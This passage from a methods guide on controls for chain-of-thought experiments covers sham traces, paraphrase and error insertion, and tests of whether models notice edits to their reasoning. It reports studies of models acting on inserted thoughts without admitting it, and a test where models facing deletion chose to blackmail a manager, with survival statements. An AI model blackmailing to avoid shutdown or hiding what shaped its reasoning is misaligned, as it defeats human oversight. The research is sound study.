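3. **Match the length in tokens for every question.** An equal average length isn't enough. *Entertain, then Cancel (2026)*, a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", matched its control sentences to a 26-token test sentence. It reported an earlier run with a 16-token control separately. With long traces, it is better to find a borrowed trace of nearly the right length than to cut a longer one in the middle of an argument.

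4. **Keep the surroundings identical.** Use the same instructions, thinking markers and opening words of the answer in every condition, including the run with the model's own trace. This requires a model that accepts prefills.

5. **Pilot the text on questions the model can answer without a trace.** About 100 are enough to reveal a large problem: if the sham turns 5 correct answers into wrong ones, the standard error of that loss is about 2 points. Repeat the answer-only run on the same questions as well, because some answers will change by chance.

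6. **Compare the result with a harmless edit.** Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they switched the patient's gender, but also 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. A short irrelevant sentence can provide a similar baseline for a sham. They also found that answer probabilities detect effects much better than counts of changed answers do. A fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of the correct answer leaves the answer itself unchanged.

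7. **Choose the texts on pilot questions and use many of them in the main study.** Pair each question with several borrowed traces, so that one unlucky match can't determine the result. Report each kind of text separately, along with its copying rate and the length of the responses.

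## Rewording the trace or inserting errors

An experimenter can also keep most of the trace and either paraphrase it or insert an error. Lanham and colleagues introduced both tests in 2023, and Resck and colleagues were still using them in October 2026. Because these tests don't remove the reasoning, they don't measure what it adds.

### What a paraphrase measures

Suppose a model scores 80% with its own trace, 79% with a paraphrase of it and 45% with no trace. The exact wording adds about 1 point and the whole trace adds 35. The small drop from paraphrasing doesn't by itself show that the trace hardly matters, because the paraphrase contains the same reasoning.

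The test can show whether the wording carries hidden information, but only if the paraphrase changes the wording substantially without changing the content. Three safeguards help ensure this.

**Hiding the question from the paraphraser helps preserve mistakes in the trace.** A capable language model that can see the question may solve it and correct a mistake while rewriting, so Lanham and colleagues withheld the question. This doesn't hide it completely, since many traces begin by restating the question.

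The paraphrase should stop before the trace states the answer, because otherwise the model can copy it. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the opening sentences for this reason. If the whole trace has to stay fixed, the experimenter can delete the answer line from both the original and the paraphrase. Earlier lines also need checking. When Wang and Reid rewrote traces for *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 60–80% of the rewrites contained the correct answer somewhere as a number.

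**Paraphrases need to be checked for changes to facts, operations and values.** In the example that Lanham and colleagues published, the model had written that "the only similarity between light and sound is that they are both waves". The paraphrase changed this claim by dropping "only", so that the two are merely similar in that they are both waves. On a multiple-choice question about what light and sound have in common, that word could decide between two options.

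### Wording that carries doubt

A paraphrase can preserve every fact and still change how the model reasons afterwards. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, a language model reworded the first part of each trace, and the original model continued from there. The researchers checked the content of 100 paraphrases against the originals by hand. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other six edits they tried, including wrong steps, from which the models usually recovered.

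The paraphraser had removed much of the hesitation. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote next. On the problem about the two-digit number, the original trace included a question about whether there was a simpler way, followed by "Let me see." The paraphrase left out both and went straight to defining N.

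The researchers argue that the models copied this confident style and stopped reasoning too early. Seven of the nine models did write shorter traces, three of them by about 60%, but the other two wrote more than three times as much as before. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised by 3 percentage points the share of logic problems that models solved in most attempts. The lack of doubt therefore probably explains some of the loss, but it doesn't explain what happened to those two models.

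An experimenter has to decide in advance whether "Wait, is that right?" is wording or content. The question states no fact, but it often leads to a check. If checking counts as part of the reasoning, the experimenter needs to tell the paraphraser to keep such phrases.

A loss of this kind can occur without the model recognising the edit. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, told four large reasoning models that one step of a trace had been paraphrased and asked them to identify it. On exam questions, the models picked the right step only a few percent of the time.

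### The same calculation in more words

Wang and Reid tested whether longer wording helps when the underlying calculation stays the same. They used four models and eight sets of questions, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answered each question with a trace, and a program converted the trace into a computation graph. Each point in the graph is a calculation, such as 12 + 8 = 20, and the links show which results each calculation uses.
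2. The model and a shared rewriter, Qwen3-32B, each wrote four concise and four verbose versions.
3. Two validators checked that every version kept the same reasoning. One was a statistical classifier that used features of the graph, and the other was a language model acting as judge. The classifier worked only on arithmetic and algebra.
4. The researchers masked the numbers with a placeholder, added "The answer is", and had the model complete the sentence.

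In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version is three bare equations, while the verbose version describes each step in a sentence.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the models were with the verbose version, for rewrites that the language-model judge accepted. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero. In the letter task, the model joins letters taken from several words.

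| Task | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.7* | +1.4* | −1.9* | 0.0 |
| SVAMP | +2.7* | +2.0* | −0.4 | +2.8* |
| MATH-500 | +6.9* | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Letters | +27.6* | +3.0* | +4.7* | +4.0* |
| Coin flip | +2.6* | −2.1* | −20.6* | +16.4* |
| StrategyQA | −2.6* | +2.3* | −2.3* | +5.7* |

Wang and Reid describe the typical gain as 1 to 4 points. They also report that longer wording helped in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and task, according to at least one validator. That count is weak evidence because both validators covered 20 of the combinations, so about 21 of the 32 would meet this standard by chance if each validator's result were independent and equally likely to show a gain or a loss. The individual intervals are more convincing, but some show gains and others show losses, and results on the coin task range from a large loss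 to a large gain.

The two validators also favoured different styles. The classifier accepted 29% of Qwen3-32B's concise GSM8K rewrites but only 13% of its verbose ones, while the language-model judge tended to favour verbose versions. The effect was typically about half as large among rewrites that passed both. A study that filters its paraphrases should therefore report how many of each kind it rejected.

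The choice of rewriter also mattered. On GSM8K, OLMo gained 0.6 points from its own longer wording and 4.1 from that of Qwen3-32B, the shared rewriter. The shared rewriter's verbose versions were generally longer, which may account for part of the difference, but a strong rewriter can also add useful hints. An earlier version of the paper describes a test with quiz questions in which naming a person or thing in the trace raised that answer's log probability by 12 to 17 nats. Even 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times as probable, which helps if the name is correct and hurts otherwise.

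### Full masking and filler

In a stricter version of the experiment, Wang and Reid masked every number in the rewrites. Across four sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems, the advantage of the verbose version became 3.24 times as large at the median. For Qwen3-4B's own rewrites on SVAMP, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points.

They take this as evidence that the prose contains useful structure. It does, but much of the increase must come from damage to the concise version, because three equations with no numbers contain almost no information, while the masked sentences still describe someone buying toys and giving some away. Wang and Reid call the result a stress test and caution against treating it as a calibrated effect size.

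They add in their abstract that filler of equal length recovered none of this amplified effect. The filler test was a separate experiment without masking, so it supports that statement only indirectly. The researchers had Qwen3-32B rewrite GSM8K's own solutions at several lengths, and they cut off the final step to prevent copying. They also padded the concise version with fluent text that contained no reasoning.

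Across six models, a concise trace of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer. Padding it to about 119 words changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. A real explanation of about 139 words beat the padded version by 2 to 25 points. Most of the benefit thus came from a very short statement of the steps. Padding added little, though for Mistral-7B it produced about a sixth of the gain from the longer explanation.

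All these rewrites differed from what the models given them would have written. In the pilot mentioned earlier, all 335 verbose rewrites failed at the first token when checked against the model's own predictions, even when the same model had written them in response to a different prompt. Failure at the first token doesn't show how unusual the rest of the text is, but it gave Wang and Reid reason to run a second experiment without any rewriting.

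### Short and long traces from the same model

For this experiment, Wang and Reid sampled many traces per question from each of 25 models. They looked for pairs in which both traces followed the same plan but one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked. For GSM8K, a program first checked that both traces contained the same kinds of operations in the same structure.

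Matching the plan matters because models write more when they are struggling. In unmatched samples from Qwen3-4B, longer traces were correct less often (reported correlation −0.25), but this correlation almost disappeared when the plans matched.

The table gives the difference in accuracy on MATH-500, long minus short, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging as a check.

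| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, trace length made almost no difference. The result is less clear for models not trained to reason, because it depends on the judge and some of these models did better with longer traces on GSM8K (Mistral-7B by 7.9 points).

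Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text in each longer trace, without telling it which trace was correct. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was correct than when it was incorrect. Checking a result was more common when the longer trace was correct, both for the DeepSeek models and for other reasoning models.

This also shows that the pairs differ in content as well as wording, which is a limit of the design. Two traces can follow the same plan even when only one verifies its result, and verification is reasoning. The experiment makes it unlikely that wordiness itself helps most reasoning models, but it can't show what changing only the wording would do.

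A paraphrase should stay close to the original in length and add no checks, names or explanations. If accuracy then changes by two or three points, hidden information in the wording may be the cause, but the rewriter's skill and the unfamiliar style can also have effects of that size.

### Errors and the stated answer

An experimenter can insert an error into one part of the trace to test whether the model needed that part. A large drop in accuracy suggests that it did, but Garcia found that the drop often depends on where the trace states its answer.

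Garcia divided worked GSM8K solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, leaving the rest unchanged. The corruptions included changes such as swapping plus and minus signs and adding one to numbers. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy, first with the line "The answer is X" kept and then with that line replaced by a placeholder sentence.

| Corrupted part | With answer line | Without answer line |
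|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Without the answer line, corrupting the middle third of the trace lowered the score most, though by only 6 points. A researcher who saw only the results with the answer line would conclude that only the final steps matter.

The pattern reversed on 60 synthetic problems whose solutions did not end by stating the answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80% to 3% when Garcia corrupted the first third of the solution, which defined the quantities, but only to 70% when Garcia corrupted the last third.

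Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the answer line was correct, bad reasoning barely lowered accuracy. Garcia concludes that models mainly copy the stated answer, which fits the first two rows. The last two rows show that the reasoning also affects accuracy. When the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger.

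### When the answer contradicts the working

The third row is the conflicting-answer test, which Garcia ran on models of several sizes. In the same basic format, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model still answered 94% of the questions correctly. Garcia also reports that the 7-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line every time in a version with a stronger wrong ending. Comparing that result with the 1% exaggerates how much the effect shrinks as model size increases.

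Models of similar size also differ in how often they follow the wrong line. Two other models with about 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, did so in 30% and 48% of cases. Position matters too, since the 7-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header before the question. The problem also occurs with a model's own traces. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong line at the end of its own traces in 69% of cases and at the end of supplied ones in 63%.

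Larger reasoning models can also adopt a wrong result. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, which it did correctly. They then changed one digit of the product in its reasoning and gave the text back to it as its "previous thought". DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and got both numbers in the final addition right, but wrote down the altered total. The study used only six word problems and a small set of long sums and products, and a model can't easily verify a 15-digit product. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the problem disappears above 32 billion parameters.

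Garcia proposes three checks for any study that corrupts traces:

1. Measure accuracy from the question alone, and continue only if the trace clearly improves on it.
2. Record where each trace states its answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end in separate runs, and report all three.

If the traces state their answers in a fixed place, the experimenter should repeat the runs with those statements removed. The experimenter should also separately test any sentence that replaces them, because one placeholder strongly affected Phi-3-mini.

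Garcia suggests that earlier corruption studies, including the 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, may have this flaw. The criticism fits tests that keep the rest of the trace fixed. In the 2023 test, however, the model wrote a new ending after the mistake. This removed the original answer line but also let the model correct the mistake.

### Why an error is not a missing step

A wrong step takes away the correct one and also gives the model something false to work with. The loss in accuracy combines the two:

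Y(own) − Y(step wrong) = [Y(own) − Y(step removed)] + [Y(step removed) − Y(step wrong)].

The first bracket is what the correct step contributed, and the second is the harm done by the false information. If a model scores 80% with its own trace, 74% without the step and 60% with the step made wrong, inserting the error lowers the score by 20 points, although the correct step contributed only 6.

Inserting an error can lower accuracy more than removing the entire trace. When Wang and Reid replaced a correct step with an incorrect one, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, models given a corrupted trace scored 9 to 34 points below their own direct answers, and close to the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. The loss therefore can't measure what one correct step had contributed.

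An insertion can change answers without replacing any reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. An expected name, such as Einstein, appeared in more than 99% of normal answers. They then added a sentence to the thinking block telling the model to avoid that name because it hated humans. The name's frequency fell to 26% in DeepSeek-R1's answers and 8% in those from two Qwen3 models. The models clearly act on what is in the block, but the fall of 73 to 92 percentage points didn't come from losing a reasoning step.

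The second bracket can also be negative. A model that is free to continue may notice the error, check the surrounding steps and do better than if the step had been missing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after as many as five wrong steps, with room to reason after each. Recovery was easier because the models had already solved these problems. Even so, a small loss in accuracy after an error does not prove that the step was unimportant.

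Inserting errors is better suited to testing whether a model follows its written reasoning when that reasoning is wrong than to measuring what the reasoning contributes. Researchers can separate the effect of losing a correct step from the effect of adding a wrong one by running the same questions with the original trace, a version with the step made wrong, and a version without the step. The model should answer immediately after each trace, and all three traces need the same ending, with no stated answer.

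The deletion must also cover later mentions of the result. If the model wrote 5 + 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18, removing only the first equation leaves the 9 in the second, so the model loses almost nothing. The experimenter can mask the later 9 or cut the trace before it, but must do the same in the other versions. Otherwise the comparison will also include the loss of the later steps.

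## Checking whether the control is unfamiliar or recognised as edited

Almost every control described so far makes the model read text it didn't write, which can distort its answers in two ways. The text may be so unlike the model's own that accuracy suffers, without any sign in the response that the model noticed. Or the model may recognise that someone has edited its reasoning and, for example, discard the text and start again. Unfamiliar text adds to the shift cost and a fresh start adds residual reasoning, so an experimenter needs to check for both.

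### How improbable the text is

The basic measure of unfamiliarity is the mean log-probability of the inserted tokens. The experimenter gives the model the question, the opening marker and the control text, and records the probability that the model assigned to each inserted token before reading it. For inserted tokens t₁ to tₙ,

mean log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | question and all earlier tokens).

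Several traces that the model wrote for the same question provide a baseline for the control text's average log-probability per token. If the model's own traces average −0.4 and the control text averages −1.6, the typical token probabilities are 67% and 20% (e raised to each average), so the control is much less like what the model would have written.

Some text is hard to predict whoever writes it, such as a list of names. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain the model is before each token, and surprise, S = −log p, measures how improbable the actual token was. When a model samples text at the standard setting (a temperature of 1), its surprise equals its entropy on average. The difference,

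excess surprise = mean of (S − H),

is therefore about zero for the model's own samples and usually positive for text from elsewhere. If the control's surprise averages 1.6 and its entropy 1.5, most of the low probability comes from the subject matter. Traces sampled at a lower temperature score below zero, so the model's own traces are still needed as a baseline.

A control's mean log-probability can hide its least likely tokens. A count from 1 to 300 is almost perfectly predictable after the first few numbers, so it may have a higher mean than a real trace, although the model would hardly ever have started counting. In a shortened trace, the unlikely part comes at the end, where the thinking block closes too early, and every word before that is the model's own. The log-probabilities of the first 20 or so tokens, the marker that closes the block and the opening words of the answer are therefore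 worth reporting separately.

A model can respond differently to texts that sound alike. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) in those with about 70 billion. A pilot on a small model could therefore miss a problem that appears in a large one.

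A model's own words can also be unexpected. In another test, the researchers asked a model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked specifically about haggis. It was more uncertain over the next few hundred tokens than when the same words followed the question about haggis, and the result was similar for all seven other topics. A trace that the model wrote for a different question may therefore match its style and still be unexpected. These experiments used simple prompts and measured uncertainty, not accuracy, so they don't show how much an unexpected trace would lower accuracy.

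### First tokens, broken answers and length

A quicker check is first-token acceptance, the share of control texts that begin with a token the model might plausibly have written. An experimenter could, for instance, accept any token with a probability of at least 1%. Wang and Reid's verbose rewrites all failed this check in their pilot. However, if a model opens nearly every trace with the same word, an ordinary text that opens with another word will fail, and almost any text will pass once the usual word is added to the front.

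The rate of malformed answers is the share of responses from which the scoring program can't extract an answer. The experimenter can measure it without access to probabilities and compares it with the rate after the model's own trace. This comparison would reveal a collapse like the one that lists of animals caused in Qwen3.5-397B, but it misses a control that makes the model give well-formed wrong answers.

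The experimenter can compare the length of the response after the control text with its length after a full trace. The median and the share of very long responses are more informative than the mean, which a few extremely long outputs can distort. A large increase suggests that the model has resumed reasoning, but it may have done so because it found the text strange or simply because it needed the missing steps. If the prompt forces a short answer, an unchanged length is only weak evidence that the model treated the control text as normal.

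### Bang's blinding index

Bang's index summarises patients' guesses about which treatment they are getting, separately for each arm of a trial:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all subjects in the arm.

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equal in number. People who answer "don't know" count only in the denominator. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that such answers may come from caution rather than real ignorance, so the index gives most weight to people who commit to a guess.

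*A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* provides a small example, with 11 people in each of two arms.

| | Guessed correctly | Guessed wrongly | Didn't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 6 | 3 | 2 | (6 − 3)/11 = 0.27 |
| Control intervention | 1 | 6 | 4 | (1 − 6)/11 = −0.45 |

The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the treatment arm runs from −0.24 to 0.78. The conventional cut-offs also differ. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats an arm as unblinded from 0.2 upwards, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* accepts values up to 0.30. The treatment arm above therefore fails only under the first cut-off.

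Judging either arm alone is also a mistake. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* discusses an acupuncture trial in which 33 patients in the real arm guessed acupuncture and 11 guessed sham, while in the sham arm 36 guessed acupuncture and 9 guessed sham. The patients evidently couldn't tell which treatment they had received, since 75% of the real arm and 80% of the sham arm guessed acupuncture. Yet the arms' indices are 0.50 and −0.60, which both look like failures of blinding. When everyone has to choose one of two answers, half the sum of the indices equals the difference between the arms in the proportion guessing acupuncture, here −0.05.

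### When the outcome gives the treatment away

Patients may guess correctly that they received the treatment because it worked, so their correct guesses don't show that belief produced the benefit. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* describes a distinction between "benign" unblinding, which comes from improvement, and "malicious" unblinding, which comes from side effects.

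Trials of psychedelic drugs show how severe unblinding can be and how hard it is to find the cause. In *Psilocybin Therapy for Clinicians With Symptoms of Depression From Frontline Care*, nobody reported knowing whether a capsule held psilocybin or niacin when it was swallowed. Two hours later, the participants and the staff looking after them could always tell. That is too early for any lasting relief from depression, so the drug's immediate effects must have revealed who had taken it.

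Later guesses are harder to interpret. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* reports guesses that participants made a year after treatment about which drug they had received. In the psilocybin group, 16 of 17 guessed correctly, as did all 16 people in the niacin group who answered. They may have remembered the experience, or judged by how their depression had changed since. The trial's blinded raters had already guessed correctly for 27 of 34 participants on day 8. The groups' depression scores differed at that stage, so the raters may have been guessing from the patients' recovery.

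Whether people recognise a treatment can also depend on the dose. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, volunteers guessed after each session which of three treatments they had received. They identified 20 micrograms of LSD 61% of the time but 10 micrograms only 38% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance. A one-sentence edit to a reasoning trace may likewise go unnoticed when a page-long edit would not, so the test has to use the same edits as the study.

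The MDMA commentary suggests measuring beliefs throughout a trial and asking what prompted them. But *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which had assessed blinding.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models records of attempts to fix software and asked whether the models had produced them. GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. Similarly, a model asked about its reasoning after reaching an implausible answer might conclude from the answer alone that someone had interfered.

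An experimenter can copy the run at the point where the inserted text ends, ask one copy whether anyone has edited its reasoning, and let the other copy answer the original problem. The guess about editing then can't depend on the answer, and asking for the guess can't affect the answer.

### What open reasoning models notice

Napa and colleagues carried out the most direct test of this kind on reasoning traces. They used GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, with questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. The six edits were:

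- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing everything the model was given
- substituting another model's trace for the same problem.

In the detection tests, the researchers edited a random half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning, the models performed at chance and did not comment on traces that were missing their second half or came from another model. The researchers therefore ran their main tests with a prompt telling the model that someone might or might not have modified its reasoning.

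With the warning, accuracy was mostly a little above 50%, often not significantly. The models usually failed to notice even the deletion of half the trace on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. With about 200 questions in each of those sets, accuracy has to reach roughly 57% to count as better than chance, so these tests could have missed a weak ability to detect edits but not a strong one. AIME has only 30 questions, so the threshold there is about 68%. The models did no better when they had to report edits while still reasoning, continuing from a trace whose first half the experimenters might have altered.

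The models were far better at finding some edits than others. When told that their trace contained an inserted step, they identified it in 42.5% to 89.5% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with only a few percent for deleted or paraphrased steps. The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest and the global climate, which stands out in a geometry proof. In a related detection test, accuracy fell below chance when the researchers replaced that sentence with one about the problem that didn't follow from the reasoning.

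Published examples suggest that missing or mismatched option letters can give an edit away. Kimi detected a deletion because the trace covered options A to G and then skipped to I. Qwen detected a substituted trace because its option letters didn't match those in the question. An experimenter can avoid such clues by checking that a borrowed or shortened trace uses the right labels and leaves no gap in a list.

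Napa and colleagues also found that models detected edits to another model's trace about as well as edits to their own. They take this as strong evidence that detection relies on a general ability to spot odd reasoning rather than special knowledge of the model's own style. That may be right, but in this comparison the models were told that another model had written the trace and were asked whether anyone had changed it since. A model that can recognise its own writing could still fail to answer that question.

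Cywiński, Bussmann and others (2025) had found similar evidence in an informal study, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, on the Alignment Forum. According to Napa and colleagues' summary, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their traces on MATH-500 problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. That exception matters for controls that insert a wrong step or answer, since those are designed to affect a decision.

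Accuracy alone does not separate real recognition of edits from noisy flagging. A score of 60% could come from a model that flags 20% of edited traces and no unedited ones, or from a model that flags 60% of edited traces and 40% of unedited ones. Real recognition probably affects a fifth of the first model's control runs, while many of the second model's flags are noise. Calculating Bang's index separately for edited and unedited traces would distinguish the two models. The first model's index is −0.6 for edited traces and 1 for unedited ones, while the second model's is 0.2 for both.

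### Acting on an edit without reporting it

Napa and colleagues did not test closed frontier models because those models' interfaces don't let experimenters prefill the trace, but they suspect that such models would be the best at detecting edits. Wang and colleagues provide the nearest available evidence, though they used questions of taste instead of reasoning problems. They selected questions on which a model consistently preferred one option, such as independent games over blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other. They then recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether it said, in answer to a follow-up question, that the text was its own.

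For Claude Opus 4.5, the inserted text was an unfinished train of thought. The results were approximately as follows.

| | Followed the inserted text | Returned to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Said the text was not its own | 11% | 24% |
| Said the text was its own | 40% | 25% |

The model disowned about 35% of the edited texts and none of the unedited ones, which shows that it could detect editing, though not always. Bang's index is 1 for the unedited texts and −0.30 for the edited ones. The negative value would suggest that the model was fooled if it were read without the other.

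In a quarter of cases, the model abandoned the inserted position while accepting the text as its own. Across all the models and kinds of insertion, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). Having another model reword the inserted thoughts made Anthropic's models much more likely to disown them but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. Returning to a preference therefore doesn't prove that the model recognised an edit, because the preference may just be strong.

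Asvin G. and Lindsey found a reason why a model's report can disagree with its internal surprise. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a prompt and then say whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the answer was complete, they replaced the model's stored representation of the prompt with that of a different prompt. This alone reversed the verdict, so the model seems to compare the answer with its earlier intention only when asked. The part of the replacement that matched the model's representations of surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict, while the rest reproduced the whole change. A model could therefore assign very low probability to a control text and still report nothing unusual about it.

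Detection also depends on how the question is worded. With the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted thoughts, compared with about 35% in the main test. Warning models beforehand raised detection, but also resistance and false alarms, so only the copies used for the recognition test should include a warning. When the researchers asked 14 models just to continue conversations containing a replaced turn, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

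If a model gets a clear warning about edits, is asked directly whether each of several hundred traces was edited, and still does no better than chance, suspicion that it could report is unlikely to explain its results in the main experiment. A model's failure to mention an edit in an ordinary run is much weaker evidence. Neither result shows that the text was familiar or that it left the model's behaviour unchanged. Hao and colleagues found that models also follow inserted thoughts without admitting it.

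These conclusions can't be assumed to hold for the strongest closed models. Wang and colleagues could not write into Opus 4.5's real thinking block, so they inserted thoughts in a visible block that imitated one. Newer Anthropic models reject prefills. An outside experimenter can still invent an earlier turn in the conversation, but can't test whether the model would detect a change to its own hidden reasoning.

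## Controls taken from the model's own samples or learned in training

An experimenter can reduce the performance lost to distribution shift by taking the control text from the model's own output, or by training a model on the control until the text is familiar.

### Resampling a single step

Bogdan and colleagues used a model's own output to measure how much individual sentences in a trace contribute. For a sentence S, the procedure is:

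1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. In each continuation, compare the sentence that takes the place of S with S itself. Keep only the continuations in which the meaning is different. Bogdan and colleagues converted the sentences into vectors and required a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in their data.
3. Cut the trace just after S and let the model continue another 100 times.
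4. Compare the answers:

effect of S = accuracy with S − accuracy with a different sentence in its place.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the full distributions of answers using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Unlike accuracy, it detects shifts from one wrong answer to another.

This control causes almost no distribution shift, because the model generated every word itself as a continuation of the text before it. The model also ends its reasoning where it normally would.

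The estimate becomes noisy when few continuations pass the filter in step 2. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with S and 50% of the time with a different sentence. If 40 of the 100 continuations have a different sentence, the standard error of the 30-point effect is about 9 points. If only 10 do, it is about 16 points. This affects calculations most, because the model often writes the same calculation again, whereas plans and expressions of doubt vary more.

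### What resampling found

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling and forced answers to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model. Calculations appeared to matter most when they forced an answer after each sentence, but plans and expressions of doubt mattered more when they resampled.

In the problem about the binary digits of 66666, the model decided in its 13th sentence to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rose sharply. Forced answers didn't show this rise, because the model had decided on a calculation but hadn't yet done it. A forced answer tests what the model can do with the text so far, while resampling tests how a sentence changes the rest of the reasoning.

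*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a test in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that a manager plans to wipe it that afternoon and that the manager is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models.

When a sentence is removed from its chain of thought, a model may write the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly and counted how many rounds it took before the idea stopped coming back. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects.

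The finding about survival statements is more convincing than the one about plans. The researchers measured these effects using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared. A trace that never mentions a plan to blackmail someone will rarely end in blackmail, so this selection would produce a large effect for plans even if the original sentence contributed little.

Resampling can also reveal an influence that is spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint, added them one sentence at a time to the same question without the hint, and let the model continue after each addition. In most of the 40 problems, the hinted answer became gradually more frequent as sentences were added, so editing any one sentence would have shown little.

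### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also compared the two kinds of control. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Some were handwritten, and some came from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For the resampled condition, they let the model continue from the insertion point many times and chose a sentence with the intended meaning.

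The first three kinds of sentence changed the rate of blackmail very little. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and some eliminated it. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a trace matters, because the model ignores or corrects text that doesn't fit.

The handwritten and resampled sentences differed in more than familiarity. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came right after a speculative idea about a passcode. A relevant objection may have more effect than a vague one regardless of who writes it. In another test, an AI agent used token probabilities to construct the inserted sentences, and these still had less effect than resampled ones, so high probability alone evidently doesn't make an edit equivalent to the model's own text.

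The advantage of resampling is also less clear in mathematics. The table shows how the text immediately after the insertion changed.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
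| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

On math problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. The blackmail results are therefore weak evidence that hand edits understate a trace's value on the problems most studies use.

### Cost, and the missing empty trace

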